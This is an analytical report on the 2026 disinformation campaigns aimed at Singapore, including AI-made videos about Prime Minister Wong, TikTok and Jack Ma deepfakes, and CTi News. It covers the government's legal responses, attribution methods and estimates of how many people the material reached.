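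Official statistics don't support the claim that the Indian share of the population is growing either. Ethnic Indians made up 9.2% of citizens and permanent residents at the 2010 census and 9.0% in 2020. These figures leave out foreigners on temporary work passes, so they don't show how many Indian nationals live in Singapore.

It is unclear how much AI the makers of the posts used, and adding misleading commentary to footage of a real crowd would not require any. A reporter who questioned Tong called earlier videos of this kind AI-generated, and Tong did not comment on that description. Goh Pei Ming, the minister of state for home affairs, told parliament in July that more fake content, some of it AI-made, was entering Singapore's online space, but Hamzah does not quote him as saying that the 14 posts were AI-made.

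The ministers said the posts came from abroad, probably from a platform based in China, and that they had no evidence of a government campaign. In the commentary *Threat of influence operations in Singapore is undefined but ever present*, Fang (2026), the head of a strategic consultancy, also considered the posts' origin and motive hard to discern.

### Why the government acted in June but not in March

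The government claimed a different harm this time. In March MDDI treated the stories about Wong as absurd inventions that most people would see through. In June Tong said the posts attacked Singapore's multiracial society and tried to divide people by race. Singapore's governments have taken such material seriously since 1964, when riots between Malays and Chinese killed 36 people. A rumour about a prime minister's resignation becomes harmless when he is still in office a few months later, but people can go on believing that one ethnic group belongs in the country less than another, and can act on that belief against their neighbours.

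OCHA also suited the June posts much better. Its list of crimes includes stirring up hostility between racial groups, presumably the offence the police suspected, although Tong did not name one in his remarks. A made-up plot inside the cabinet does not clearly match any crime on the list, so POFMA was the natural choice for the videos about Wong.

POFMA would have been poorly suited to the posts in June, because most of the five claims are opinions or predictions, which the law does not cover. A correction direction would also have left the posts online beside a notice, and the claim that a culture is "fundamentally Chinese" cannot be disproved in a notice. FICA was another possibility, since a private individual can be a foreign principal. But the minister would have needed grounds to suspect that such a principal was behind the posts, whereas an officer using OCHA needs only to suspect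 the crime itself.

Another difference is that YouTube had removed most of the videos and accounts that MDDI knew of by 5 March, whereas the 14 posts were evidently still available on services owned by three companies when the police stepped in. YouTube acted under its spam rules, which apply regardless of a video's subject. The three companies have rules against hate speech, but a claim that Singapore owes its stability to its Chinese majority may well not break them.

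Tong's explanation distinguishes the two cases less clearly. A reporter asked whether many people had watched the videos, and whether the government might be drawing attention to them if few had. Tong gave no figures. He said traction was not the only issue, because the videos could undermine social cohesion, and that the government had to act, especially when such material came from a foreign source. He made a similar argument in 2019 when he warned about "slow drip" falsehoods.

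If that reasoning holds for posts about race, it also applies to some extent to months of videos claiming that the country's leadership has collapsed. The videos about Wong may well have come from abroad too, although MDDI did not say so in March. The suspected crime is therefore a better explanation than the posts' foreign origin for why the government treated the posts and the videos differently.

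Unlike a correction, the June order also stopped people in Singapore from seeing the posts on the three companies' services, so anyone who wanted to judge them had to rely on the ministry's summary. Immigration from India is a legitimate political subject, and opposition politicians have long criticised Singapore's trade agreement with India for letting in too many professionals. The five claims go well beyond that criticism, but a law that lets police officers block opinions about an ethnic group could silence ordinary complaints about immigration policy unless they use it carefully.

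The order did not cover everything either. Goh said the material had spread from the original platform to other platforms and websites. Tong listed directions only to Google, Meta and X, which would not apply to the presumed source. A creator could also reword a blocked post and upload it again.

The directions were the first known blocking orders against this run of Chinese-language posts and videos, but the government had issued similar orders before. It had used FICA against Guo Wengui's network in 2024 and blocked six inauthentic news sites in April 2026. No published evidence connects those sites with the videos. The police had also used OCHA before, mainly against scams. In September 2025, for instance, they issued a directive to Meta over scammers impersonating officials on Facebook.

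### Questions about the law in July

On 7 July, a month after the order, the nominated member of parliament Neo Kok Beng asked whether laws such as FICA and POFMA were too reactive. Goh replied that the government regularly reviewed its laws to keep them "fit for purpose", Hamzah reported. Goh also mentioned the option of "going upstream", which could mean acting against the source of such material or preparing the public before it arrives. Hamzah did not specify which Goh meant and mentioned no plan for a new law.

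Neo's criticism is fair, since all three laws depend on an official noticing something that is already online. But a system that blocked material before publication would have to judge it by its likely content or author, and its mistakes would harm people who had done nothing wrong. Warning people earlier is easier to justify, and Goh pointed to the SG101 website and to briefings and workshops on foreign interference.

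Like MDDI in March, Goh called a discerning population the most important defence. MDDI had cited public discernment as a reason not to issue corrections, whereas Goh was defending an order the police had already given. The government seems to rely on public education alone unless it considers the harm serious, in which case it also uses its legal powers.

### AI-made women on TikTok

On 13 July CNA reported on a network of at least 30 TikTok accounts that had published more than 550 videos since October 2025. Nearly all showed attractive women speaking to the camera. According to *Warning! Network Using AI-Generated Beautiful Women Spreads Fake News Targeting Multiple Countries* (2026), an account of the study in the Thai newspaper Thairath, software had generated or altered more than 98% of the videos, and nearly 90% contained false or misleading material about Singapore or Malaysia.

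CNA examined more than 550 TikTok videos and judged about 500 of them, or about nine-tenths, false or misleading. CNA's *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026) gives the smaller figure, while Thairath gives the larger. CNA attributes the three million views to the 500 false or misleading videos, and Thairath seems to attribute them to all 550. Either way, the average is between 5,000 and 6,000 views per video.

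CNA counted about one video in ten as neither false nor misleading, although almost all the videos were made or altered with AI. Operators have good reason to include some accurate material, because it makes an account look more like a news source. Because some of the AI videos were accurate, a platform could not find the false ones just by detecting AI.

One invented story claimed that Singapore's foreign minister had travelled to plead with China and Indonesia not to open a shipping route that would bypass Singapore's port. No such trip took place. Ships can already avoid the Strait of Malacca by using Indonesia's Sunda and Lombok straits, but this takes longer for most voyages between East Asia and Europe, which is why many still pass Singapore.

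The judgement "false or misleading" is probably less certain for the material about Malaysia than for the claim about the minister's trip. Some clips claimed that policies discriminating against Malaysian Chinese had held back the country's development. Malaysia has given preference to Malays and other indigenous groups in areas such as education and business since the early 1970s, and economists disagree about how much this has harmed the economy. A clip could exaggerate the effect or invent examples, but the basic claim is a political opinion that many Malaysians share.

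The 98% figure raises a different problem, because experts quoted in the investigation warned that people may no longer be able to recognise AI-made videos by looking at them. If so, a journalist's impression that a woman looks artificial is weak evidence. CNA's better evidence was that the same faces, voices and scripts appeared on several accounts, which posted at similar times. A real presenter would be unlikely to appear under several identities reading the same script, unless someone had copied her.

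Some of the women may have been copied from real people. A video that makes a real woman appear to speak a script is a deepfake in the strict sense, unlike a video of a wholly invented woman. The real woman has her own grounds for complaint, whatever the script says about Singapore.

CNA told TikTok about the network, and TikTok closed two accounts that CNA had given as examples. TikTok said they had broken its rules on deceptive behaviour, which cover manipulation, impersonation, spam and fake reviews. Thairath mentions no action against the other accounts. Much as YouTube had in February, TikTok acted after journalists had found the accounts, and it applied rules about how accounts behave.

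This network resembles the YouTube channels about Wong more closely than the other later cases do. Both were active from late 2025, both reused scripts, and the story about the shipping route is close to the one about Hainan's port. Benjamin Ang of RSIS had written in February that TikTok channels were producing such videos. A single operator could have run the accounts on both platforms, or separate operators could have noticed that stories about Singapore's decline attracted viewers. Thairath said only that the TikTok clips might come from a single producer.

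### Jack Ma's likeness on YouTube

Two weeks later CNA reported on some 260 YouTube videos that used the likeness of Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese online shopping company Alibaba. The videos had more than a million views and mixed praise for Singapore with falsehoods about it (*Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube*, 2026).

The number of videos is again uncertain. NUS School of Computing's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube*, a notice about the same investigation, repeats CNA's headline but gives the number as "over 300" in its text. The notice concerns an interview with Anthony Tung, so the higher figure may come from an earlier stage of CNA's work. CNA could later have dropped duplicates, or videos in which the fake Ma did not discuss Singapore. The lower figure is safer because CNA itself published it.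 Both sources give more than a million views, or about 3,800 per video if the total is 260.

Some of the videos in CNA's February sample had already used this format, with a deepfake of Charlie Munger. Munger and Ma are both famous for making money, so viewers might take their opinions of a country's prospects seriously. Ma also has the advantage of speaking Mandarin.

The praise is harder to explain if the aim was only to damage Singapore, though it might make the criticism that follows seem fair or keep Singaporean viewers watching. It might equally come from an operator who wanted videos about Singapore, whether favourable or critical, because they earned money.

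YouTube's labelling rule applies to the videos even if they contain praise, but viewers could not tell from a label which of the statements about Singapore are false.

The resemblance to the Munger videos is the only published link to the campaign exposed in February. This link is weak because operators around the world use famous faces in this way and can easily see which ones work for others.

### An invented meeting in Jakarta

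In the next case, social media posts in October alleged that two Indonesian public figures had visited Singapore's ambassador, Kwok Fook Seng, at his residence in Jakarta on 18 October. CNA's *‘Clearly disinformation’* (2026) identifies the two as Dino Patti Djalal, a former deputy foreign minister, and Saiful Mujani, a professor of political science.

CNN Indonesia's *Dino Patti Bantah Temui Dubes Singapura* (2026) reported that Dino denied the visit on 25 October and joked that he would now invite the ambassador to a meal. The embassy also rejected the claim and said it would work with Indonesia's communications ministry to address it (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore embassy rejects claims of meeting with Indonesian figures, says it’s ‘disinformation’*). The story named a date, a place and the people present, so those people could answer it directly. Outsiders can rarely prove that a private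 meeting did not happen, but nobody has produced evidence against the denials.

CNA's *Coordinated disinformation campaigns target Singapore over Indonesia markets and made-up meeting* (2026) followed on 29 October. CNA had found close to 400 posts on several platforms, with nearly 12 million views in total. A day later, *Kempen Palsu Siber Sasarkan Singapura* (2026), in Singapore's Malay-language daily Berita Harian, gave the same number of posts.

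The 400 posts spread at least two stories, one about the meeting and another falsely linking Singapore to a steep fall in Indonesia's stock market. CNA's total does not show how many views each story received. The headline describes the campaigns as coordinated, but CNA's summary attributes only some of the posts to accounts that "appeared to be working in concert". The rest could have come from Indonesians who believed the stories and passed them on, in which case many of the 12 million views would be of misinformation shared in good faith.

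These stories averaged about 30,000 views per post, far more than the TikTok or Jack Ma videos. Indonesia has more than 280 million people, and a secret meeting between a foreign ambassador and local public figures is domestic news there. The stock market story also drew on existing financial ties, since Singapore has long been Indonesia's largest source of foreign investment and many rich Indonesians keep money there.

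Singapore's laws were of little use in this case. A minister can use POFMA only if a false statement reaches the public in Singapore, and even then an order would have shown corrections only to users in Singapore, while the posts were evidently meant for Indonesians. Besides denying the story, the embassy could probably do no more than work with the Indonesian ministry.

Nothing published links these posts to the videos about Wong. The posts had a different main subject and were presumably aimed at a different country, and reports on them do not mention AI-made presenters or synthetic voices. The posts and the February videos both spread falsehoods about Singapore, which is a reason to record them together but not evidence of a single campaign.

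### CNA Verify's first year

CNA credits the Indonesian study to CNA Verify, its unit for investigating disinformation operations. On 10 November, CNA marked the unit's first year with a letter from its editor-in-chief. The letter describes fact-checking as a basic duty of all trusted journalism and distinguishes it from CNA Verify's work. An investigation of a claim that Wong has resigned, for example, would cover not only whether it is true but also which accounts are spreading it, whether they are connected and where the story started.

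The unit must have begun its work around November 2025, about when the videos about Wong surfaced. A team was now looking for such cases, which may explain part of their apparent rise during 2026. An earlier series of Mandarin videos might have gone uncounted. After the Indonesian case, Fang (2026) wrote in *Why information resilience matters more than ever for Singapore’s national security* that the threat of foreign information manipulation was growing and evolving. He may well be right, since the tools have become cheaper, but a list of CNA's investigations cannot show it. That would require searching the same platforms with the same method over several successive years.

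The day after the letter, CNA's *Why Singapore is a prime target for disinformation campaigns* (2026) described the invented meeting as the latest of several cases that CNA Verify had investigated. The unit concentrates on operations against Singapore, so its cases don't show whether Singapore is targeted more often than other small countries. The Guardian counted more than 56,000 anonymous videos attacking Britain's governing party, far more than all of CNA's samples together. That comparison proves little, because Britain has over ten times as many people and the counts used different methods.

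### CTi News and its reply

On 30 November, CNA Verify published its next study, on CTi News, a Taiwanese broadcaster with presenters, studios and a public address. Its owner, the Want Want group, is a food and media business with large operations in mainland China. Taiwan's media regulator refused to renew the licence of CTi's cable news channel in 2020, and CTi moved online. CTi accuses the governing Democratic Progressive Party of suppressing the channel, according to ETtoday's *周玉琴喊冤中天不買帳！ 六點批她「沒向民進黨遞投名狀」* (2026).

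CNA Verify used AI to help analyse 370 videos that five CTi YouTube channels published between November 2025 and September 2026. It found at least one false, misleading or unproven claim about Singapore, Wong or both in 186 of them, about half, according to a Malaysian newspaper's report of the study, *调查：台湾中天新闻186视频 涉传播新加坡不实讯息* (薛, 2026). CNA's *Distorted ‘facts’, personal attacks* (2026) gives the figure as "over 180".

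At least 50 videos repeated inaccurate or unsupported claims that had already circulated on Chinese social media or self-published news accounts. CTi presented these claims as regular news about Singapore. Other videos took a real event out of context and added false details or unproven causes. *星媒揭中天假訊息傳播手法* (2026), published by 台灣大紀元, the Taiwanese edition of a newspaper hostile to Beijing, reported scholars' view that such claims gain credibility because they seem to come from an independent Taiwanese source.

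The clearest example is an interview that never took place. On 28 December 2025, the host of a CTi talk show, reading from a large board of text, claimed that Wong had spoken to CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, a week earlier. Wong had supposedly promised to cooperate with American limits on chip exports to China and to stop China from getting more chips through Singapore. CBC told CNA Verify that it had no record of an interview, and the Prime Minister's Office website did not carry one either.

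The story had a plausible setting, because in February 2025 Singapore had charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted American chips. It also resembled the February 2026 videos that called Singapore an American pawn. In 2024, somebody had used deepfakes to attribute false statements about American and Chinese policy to Lee Hsien Loong. CTi similarly attributed false statements to Wong, but it used a presenter and a board, a method much older than generative AI.

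A second group of videos concerned Singapore's soldiers, who have trained in Taiwan since the 1970s under an arrangement called Project Starlight. According to *星媒揭186支爭議影片 中天認疏漏下架* (施, 2026), CTi presented a personal commentary in the online magazine *Asia Times* as Singapore's official position. After Singapore's defence ministry publicly corrected the story, CTi published six videos that did not mention the correction. One showed a caption for three minutes saying that Wong had decided to withdraw the troops.

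CTi replied on 1 December with a three-point statement, which 施 summarises. CTi admitted that it had not verified the supposed interview and the material about chips, said it had removed the videos concerned, and promised to review its editing and checking. It defended its reporting on the soldiers, saying that the programme had named the foreign outlet the story came from. It said it would ask its producers to separate news from expert comment more clearly in titles. It also objected to varied commentary on world affairs being grouped with false information.

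That objection has some merit. CNA's figure of 186 combines false claims with unproven ones, and the accounts of the study by 薛 and 施 do not give a separate number for each. A talk show can last an hour, and one unsupported remark by a guest would have been enough to include it in the total. Using AI for the analysis adds another source of error, because a program that sorts transcripts can mistake a guest's speculation for an assertion or miss a claim made only on screen. So the study supports the conclusion that CTi often broadcast unreliable claims about Singapore, but not that half of these videos were fabrications.

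The defence is much weaker for the claim about the soldiers. A caption announcing that Wong had decided to bring them home is a statement of fact, and citing a foreign magazine doesn't make it accurate when the magazine had printed one writer's opinion. The defence ministry had already denied the story by the time the six later videos appeared.

Singapore had also complained about the same broadcaster in 2013. That December, after a riot in Little India, a host on CTi's programme *News Tornado* claimed that Lee Hsien Loong had promised to cane the 27 rioters the police had caught. The Singapore Trade Office in Taipei (2013) pointed out that Lee had written only that the culprits would face the full force of the law. A commentator on the programme also said that officials could change the locks on public flats as they pleased. *News Tornado* published clarifications on Facebook, but the office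 complained that they left many errors uncorrected.

Taiwan's regulator later fined CTi's cable channel repeatedly. One set of penalties, NT$1.6 million (about US$51,000) for failing to verify information before broadcast, brought the channel's fines for that year to NT$5.53 million, according to Shan in *NCC fines CtiTV NT$1.6m for fact-checking failures*. The regulator imposed them under a satellite broadcasting law that probably does not apply to programmes CTi publishes only on YouTube, so losing the cable licence may have left the broadcaster with less supervision than before.

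No published evidence connects CTi with the anonymous channels about Wong. CTi and the subtitles of those channels' videos both used traditional characters, but so does almost everyone else who publishes in Taiwan or Hong Kong. CTi's producers and the anonymous operators could have drawn on the same rumours from Chinese social media.

YouTube's usual response would also not have worked on CTi. YouTube closed the channels that attacked Wong because they broke its rules on spam and deception, and a broadcaster that produces its own shows under its own name does not break those rules just by getting a story wrong. But CTi has a reputation to protect and an office that journalists can contact. Within a day of CNA publishing its findings, CTi had admitted some of its errors and taken videos down, which none of the anonymous operators is known to have done.

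## Who made the videos and why

As far as the public record shows, nobody had identified the makers of the videos about Wong by early December 2026. In its answer of 5 March, the latest known official statement, MDDI promised to investigate the videos with the platforms but named no suspect. In a statement quoted by Malay Mail, YouTube explained why it had closed the channels but did not say who owned them.

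The Online Citizen wrote in March of "suspected foreign or well-funded backing", but did not say who suspected it or why. Foreign backing is plausible. The videos did not need much funding, since those in CNA's sample probably cost a few hundred dollars in total.

Google, which owns YouTube, does sometimes attribute campaigns to a country. According to its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026), it closed 147 YouTube channels with Chinese-language content in January and linked them to China. The month and the language fit the videos about Wong. But Google has closed large numbers of China-linked channels for years, and its bulletins do not name the channels, so outsiders cannot compare the 147 with CNA's sample. A small campaign could still have been attributed, since Google linked a campaign of just two blogs to China in the following quarter, according to its *Influence Operations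 Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026).

### How investigators attribute a campaign

Attribution means establishing, with a stated degree of confidence, who ran a campaign. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence into three kinds. Technical evidence consists of the traces that accounts and equipment leave, such as internet addresses and payments. Behavioural evidence is how the accounts act. Contextual evidence covers what they publish, when they publish it, and who gains from it.

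Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) uses the same three kinds of evidence and separates what anyone can find from what only a platform holds. For YouTube channels, the division is roughly as follows.

| Evidence | What outsiders can see | What only YouTube can see |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | When a channel opened; links in its descriptions | Email addresses behind the account; internet addresses used to log in; who receives any advertising income |
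| Behavioural | Upload times; repeated scripts, pictures and keywords | Which accounts the same person manages; attempts to get round a ban |
| Contextual | Stories, language, timing and likely beneficiaries | Similarities to campaigns the company has already investigated |

Microsoft counts account creation dates among the data that only platforms hold, but YouTube makes them public.

According to Smith and colleagues, financial records are often the strongest evidence and the hardest to obtain. YouTube has to know whom it pays, so it should have a name and a bank account for any channel that earned money. It would have no such record for a channel that never qualified for payment. The Singapore government can demand information from platforms under FICA, but MDDI did not say in March whether it had done so.

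Platform data can mislead too, because operators can hide their location with a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another country. Outsiders also have to take a platform's conclusions largely on trust because, as Smith and colleagues point out, platforms do not publish the technical data behind them. For example, Google's *TAG Bulletin* (2025) linked 382 YouTube channels to a Russian consulting firm in a two-sentence entry.

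Websites are easier for outsiders to trace. *Networks of Inauthentic News Sites and the Risk of Hostile Information Campaigns* (Ang and Leong, 2024) examined five sites that posed as news outlets from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Turkey. All five shared one internet address in Hong Kong, and their pictures came from a server registered by a public relations company, Shanghai Haixun. Other investigators traced the sites that the Russian state broadcaster RT used to get around an EU ban. They counted a site as RT's only if at least two technical signs matched, such as its internet address and the code it used to measure visitors.

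Both investigations relied on records that a website's owner leaves with other companies. Running a YouTube channel doesn't create such records, because every channel is on Google's servers.

Microsoft rates its confidence in its conclusions as low, moderate or high. High confidence requires good information but does not mean certainty. Low confidence means the information is too fragmentary or poorly corroborated to support a solid conclusion.

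Investigators must also decide how much responsibility a government bears. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale by Jason Healey, a specialist in cyber conflict. It ranges from governments that try to stop a campaign to those that run it with their own staff. In between, a government may ignore a campaign, encourage it, shape it through informal contacts, coordinate it or order it. Officials who repeat a campaign's stories may be encouraging it, but showing that they ordered it usually requires private records such as instructions or payments. Evidence that somebody in China made a video therefore does not by itself show that the Chinese government was responsible.

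### Three possible makers

A state, or a company working for one, might have wanted to weaken trust in Singapore's leaders. Judging only by who gains, China is the obvious candidate, because stories about Hainan overtaking Singapore make it look good and the accusation that Singapore is an American pawn suits its foreign policy. But several governments can gain from the same story, and Microsoft warns of "false flag" campaigns, which one country designs to look like another's work.

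A content farm would want advertising income, so it would stop making videos about Wong when another subject drew more viewers.

The makers could also be enthusiasts who believe what they publish, such as Chinese nationalists or Singaporeans with a grievance. Or they could be freelancers who sell scripts and finished videos to whoever pays. In his article for RSIS, Ang listed political agendas, advertising revenue and future scams as possible motives, and did not choose between them.

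The table compares these explanations with five clues from reporting on the videos. Its judgements are inferences, since no investigator has published such a comparison.

| Clue | State or its contractor | Content farm | Enthusiasts or freelancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional characters | Possible, if it already worked on Taiwan | Good fit | Good fit, if they live in Taiwan or Hong Kong |
| Other leaders as targets | Depends on which leaders | Good fit | Possible |
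| Contradictory stories about America | Possible, but an odd choice | Good fit | Poor fit for one believer, good for several people |
| Low cost | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Quick replacement of channels | Fits | Fits | Possible, with more effort |

### Testing the explanations

The traditional characters are better evidence of the intended audience than of the maker. They suggest viewers in Taiwan, Hong Kong or Chinese communities overseas. That makes commercial sense, because mainland China blocks YouTube and Taiwan's population is more than five times the number of Singapore's citizens and permanent residents. But a contractor that already made videos for Taiwan might have kept its usual settings.

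The use of AI-made Chinese-language videos does not point to Beijing either. Li's *Artificial Applause* describes more than a dozen YouTube channels that praised Taiwan and criticised China, all of which began posting such videos after December 2024. In some, AI-generated young women told viewers how Taiwan had amazed them. Later videos featured an invented European Union official who predicted that Taiwan would join the United Nations. One AI-generated presenter had the name of a BBC host who died in 2017. Some of the videos about Singapore similarly used the late Charlie Munger.

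Li, a researcher at the Taiwan FactCheck Center, could not establish the makers' intent but thought the videos seemed aimed at viewers who might donate or bring in streaming income. The videos' politics were nearly the opposite of those in a story about Hainan ruining Singapore, but the makers used much the same method.

The channels in CNA's sample also carried videos attacking other world leaders, according to the South China Morning Post. This would fit a content farm, which needs new subjects, but it could also fit a state that had quarrelled with all of those leaders. Knowing which leaders were attacked would help distinguish between the two, but the summaries of CNA's work do not give their names.

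The videos called Singapore both a pawn of America and a traitor to it. This contradiction is evidence against a government having made them, though weaker evidence than it first seems. Smith and colleagues describe a Russian approach that spreads conflicting versions of events to overwhelm people. Their example is the state outlet Sputnik, which gives English and Spanish readers different stories. But the stories about Singapore contradicted each other in one language on one platform, which looks more like a content farm trying out whatever might draw viewers. Several makers with different opinions could also have produced them, but a single enthusiast is unlikely to have done so.

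The videos' low cost doesn't help identify who made them, because anyone can afford a dollar or two per video. The quick replacement of channels also does little to distinguish a farm from a contractor, since both would have the files and software ready. How long an operator keeps replacing channels would be better evidence, because a farm that keeps losing its income should eventually give up or change the subject.

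CNA found signs of coordination among about ten of the channels, so unconnected enthusiasts almost certainly did not run them. A single enthusiast, a farm or a contractor could have run them all. The other 20 or more channels may have had different makers, so more than one explanation could be right.

The strength of a clue depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than under another. A clue that is equally likely under both, such as low cost, does not help decide between them. If, for illustration, contradictory stories were twice as likely from a content farm as from a state, someone who had thought the two equally probable should now favour the farm by two to one. If the traditional characters and the attacks on other leaders were each also twice as likely from a farm, the odds would rise to eight to one (2 × 2 × 2).

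That multiplication works only if the clues are independent, and these are not. All three could follow from the makers wanting as many Chinese-speaking viewers as possible, so the real odds should be much closer to even.

A content farm is still the most likely maker of most of the videos. This inference deserves only low confidence on Microsoft's scale, because a state's contractor could have left all the same clues.

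### Creators in China and the firm Wubianjie

In June 2026 a reporter asked Edwin Tong, a minister, whether the 14 hostile posts about Singapore's Indian community were a coordinated campaign by a state, "notably China". Tong replied that there was currently no evidence of a coordinated campaign by any government, according to MHA's transcript. He thought the posts were "likely generated organically by various foreign netizens". He was not discussing the February videos, so his answer does not rule out that a government made them.

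The Straits Times examined five of the accounts behind the 14 posts, and The Star reported its findings in *Anti-Indian posts on Singapore*. One account was a Chinese-language Facebook page called Singapore Fun House, with more than 86,000 followers. It started in 2020 as a fan page for a Taiwanese actor, then became a page of facts about Malaysia, and took its present name in June 2022. Seven of its nine managers were in Hong Kong, one was in the United States, and one did not disclose a location.

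The page mixed celebrity gossip and food reviews with claims that Indians were taking over Singapore. It also linked to several similar-looking websites whose privacy policies all listed the same operator, Wubianjie, a digital marketing company in the Chinese port city of Qinhuangdao. A second Facebook group that had shared anti-Indian material also linked to Wubianjie's sites.

Researchers in Taiwan already knew of Wubianjie. The Online Citizen's *Chinese marketing firm embedded pro-Beijing narratives in Taiwan lifestyle pages, RSF finds* (2026) summarises a Reporters Without Borders investigation of the company. By its own account, Wubianjie has 163 editorial staff and 761 Facebook pages with 61 million followers. The pages mostly offer health advice, quotations and celebrity news, with links to content farms and advertisements, but they occasionally carry political posts. In March 2026,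 a page for older Taiwanese readers posted an argument that Iran could weaken American resolve without winning a war, and later removed it.

Wubianjie has had contact with Chinese officials. In 2020 the state broadcaster in its home city announced a partnership with it, and four months later provincial propaganda officials visited its offices. Austin Wang, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, believes the company has at least "some form of tacit understanding with the authorities". The contacts make that plausible, but they don't show that an official ordered any post. On Healey's scale, they would be fairly weak evidence that a state had shaped a campaign.

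Wubianjie's connection to the anti-Indian posts may also be indirect. The Facebook page sent readers to the company's websites, but that does not prove that the company's staff ran the page. Wubianjie says it also works with 460 partner pages, and an independent owner might post the company's links for a share of the income.

The Straits Times found no evidence that Wubianjie or any other single company was behind the three YouTube accounts it examined. All three had uploaded material from Chinese platforms. One, which had 199 subscribers and gave its location as the United States, republished videos from a storyteller on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. The storyteller has more than five million followers there, and a video claiming that Indians were taking over Singapore had drawn over 66,000 likes since 1 June. A Hong Kong channel seemed to have taken a comedian's sketches from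 the video site Bilibili and inserted what looked like AI-made news broadcasts.

Tong's word "organically" fits these YouTube accounts better than it fits a Facebook page with nine managers. But he was answering a question about governments, and a company can spread posts for its own reasons. Both explanations can be true if individuals in China made much of the material for their own followers, and companies and reposters then spread it to platforms Singaporeans use.

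The newspaper also found former permanent residents of Singapore, originally from China, who ran accounts on Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. They used AI-generated videos to criticise the blocking order as an attack on free expression. MHA would not say whether it had ordered platforms to block any of their posts.

In the Straits Times podcast *Disinformation campaigns out of China*, which had Ang as one of its guests, Zachariah (2026) described independent creators in China who disparage Singapore, "its politicians and minorities". This description is closer to the videos about Wong because it mentions politicians, but it does not identify who made them.

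No published evidence connects Wubianjie with those videos. But reposting from Chinese platforms could explain why Ang's team found the same scripts on channels that looked quite different. It might also explain the traditional Chinese subtitles, if people in Hong Kong or Taiwan added them to scripts from the mainland. Both are guesses that someone could test by searching Douyin and Bilibili for earlier versions of the February scripts. Reposting would not explain why some of the channels opened within minutes of each other.

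### Profit and politics together

Several researchers doubt that outsiders can tell whether the motive in cases like these is profit or politics. Ang and Leong studied the Haixun sites and a second network of supposed news outlets, and could not tell whether the sites' owners wanted to influence opinion, promote businesses or both. Commercial articles made up 64% of the content on one Haixun site, while other articles in the networks suited a foreign country's political interests. Ang and Leong also warned that a government or anyone else could hire an existing network when it became useful, for example before an election. Fang was also unsure of the motive behind the June posts.

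The distinction is hard to make for a firm like Wubianjie, which can build an audience with harmless posts and earn money from links. When a political post appears, readers can't tell from the post whether a client paid for it, the firm wanted to please officials, or an employee expected it to draw clicks. ASPI had described a similar mixture in Shadow Play, a campaign it thought a commercial operator might have run with some state backing.

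Spending on advertisements could sometimes show whether a channel was run for profit or for political ends. Meta said in March 2026 that it had removed a network from China that tried to undermine Taiwan's ruling party, The Online Citizen reported. The network had spent about US$15,000 on Facebook and Instagram advertising. A content farm may buy advertisements too, but only if it expects to earn back more than it spends. If the owners of the channels about Wong paid to promote their videos, YouTube could compare what they spent with what they earned.

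## Whether the videos reached and persuaded people

The videos about Wong could change opinion in Singapore only if people there watched them and believed some of what they heard. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, treat these as separate steps, "receive" and "accept", following earlier work on public opinion. Measuring the first step requires three numbers: the views YouTube recorded, the share that came from people rather than bots, and the share of those people who were in Singapore. CNA gave a rough figure for the recorded views, but nobody has published the other two numbers or any measurement of whether viewers changed their minds.

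### Recorded views and bots

CNA reported only that the videos had "millions" of views in total. Across the nearly 300 videos, two million views would average about 6,700 each, and five million about 17,000. Either average would be more than the fake Jack Ma videos drew and less than Shadow Play's 27,000 per video. A few videos probably had most of the views.

The videos had fewer viewers than views, because someone who watches five of them adds five views. YouTube does not say exactly how long someone must watch an ordinary video before it counts as a view, and a 20-minute video about Wong's fall can gain one from someone who left long before the end. For Shorts, its brief vertical videos, YouTube has counted every start or replay as a view since March 2025.

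The South China Morning Post reported that experts had suggested to CNA that bots or other automation could be responsible for the views, but it gave no estimate of how many views might be fake. An operator might buy automated views to make a video look popular or to raise it in search results. A contractor whose client pays for reach could use them to inflate its numbers.

A content farm has less to gain from bots, because YouTube does not pay for views it identifies as fake and can penalise the channel. If a farm made most of the videos, that is weak evidence that many of the views were real. But even a farm might buy fake views for a new channel that has no audience yet.

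Outsiders can look for signs of bots, such as a video with 100,000 views and three comments, or views that arrive at the same rate all day and night. These signs are unreliable, since people who sell views often sell comments too. YouTube has much better evidence, including how long each viewer stayed and what else the account watched, but has published none of it for these channels.

### From views to people in Singapore

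Fawzi told parliament that Singaporeans were exposed to AI-generated misinformation and scams at "unprecedented scale and speed", but he was talking about such material in general. YouTube shows only a channel's owner which countries its views come from, so only YouTube and the operators know how many views of these videos came from Singapore.

The table below illustrates how many residents one million recorded views could represent under three sets of assumptions, and is not an estimate. Each figure is the number of views multiplied by the share that came from people and by the share of those that came from Singapore, then divided by the number of videos each viewer watched.

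| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of views from people | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Share of those from Singapore | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| Views per viewer | 5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Singapore residents reached | 1,200 | 20,000 | 240,000 |

SingStat's household figures imply that about two million residents speak Mandarin as their first or second language at home. The low estimate of residents reached is 0.06% of that group, the middle estimate is 1% and the high estimate is 12%. If the true total was three million views, the number of residents reached would probably rise less than threefold, because some of the extra views would come from people already counted.

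The high result is 200 times the low one, mostly because the share of views from Singapore is uncertain. Taiwan has about 23 million people, so if Mandarin speakers in Singapore and Taiwan were equally likely to watch, Singapore would supply about 8% of their combined views, and a smaller share once other countries were included. People in Singapore have more reason to search for news about their prime minister, which would raise the share, but the traditional-character subtitles suggest an audience elsewhere.

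View counts also leave out people who read a false claim in a title, such as "fallen from power", and scrolled past. YouTube has told creators that, for half of all channels and videos, viewers click on 2% to 10% of the titles they see. If every view came from such a click and the rate was 5%, one million views would mean that YouTube had displayed the titles 20 million times. Many of those displays would have been to the same people, and seeing a title probably has much less effect than watching a whole video.

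### The breakout scale

*The Breakout Scale* (2020), a Brookings Institution essay by Ben Nimmo, proposes a way to compare influence operations without relying on view counts. Nimmo has investigated such operations for the research company Graphika and later for Meta and OpenAI. His scale has six categories, based on whether a campaign's material "breaks out" of the community where its operators planted it.

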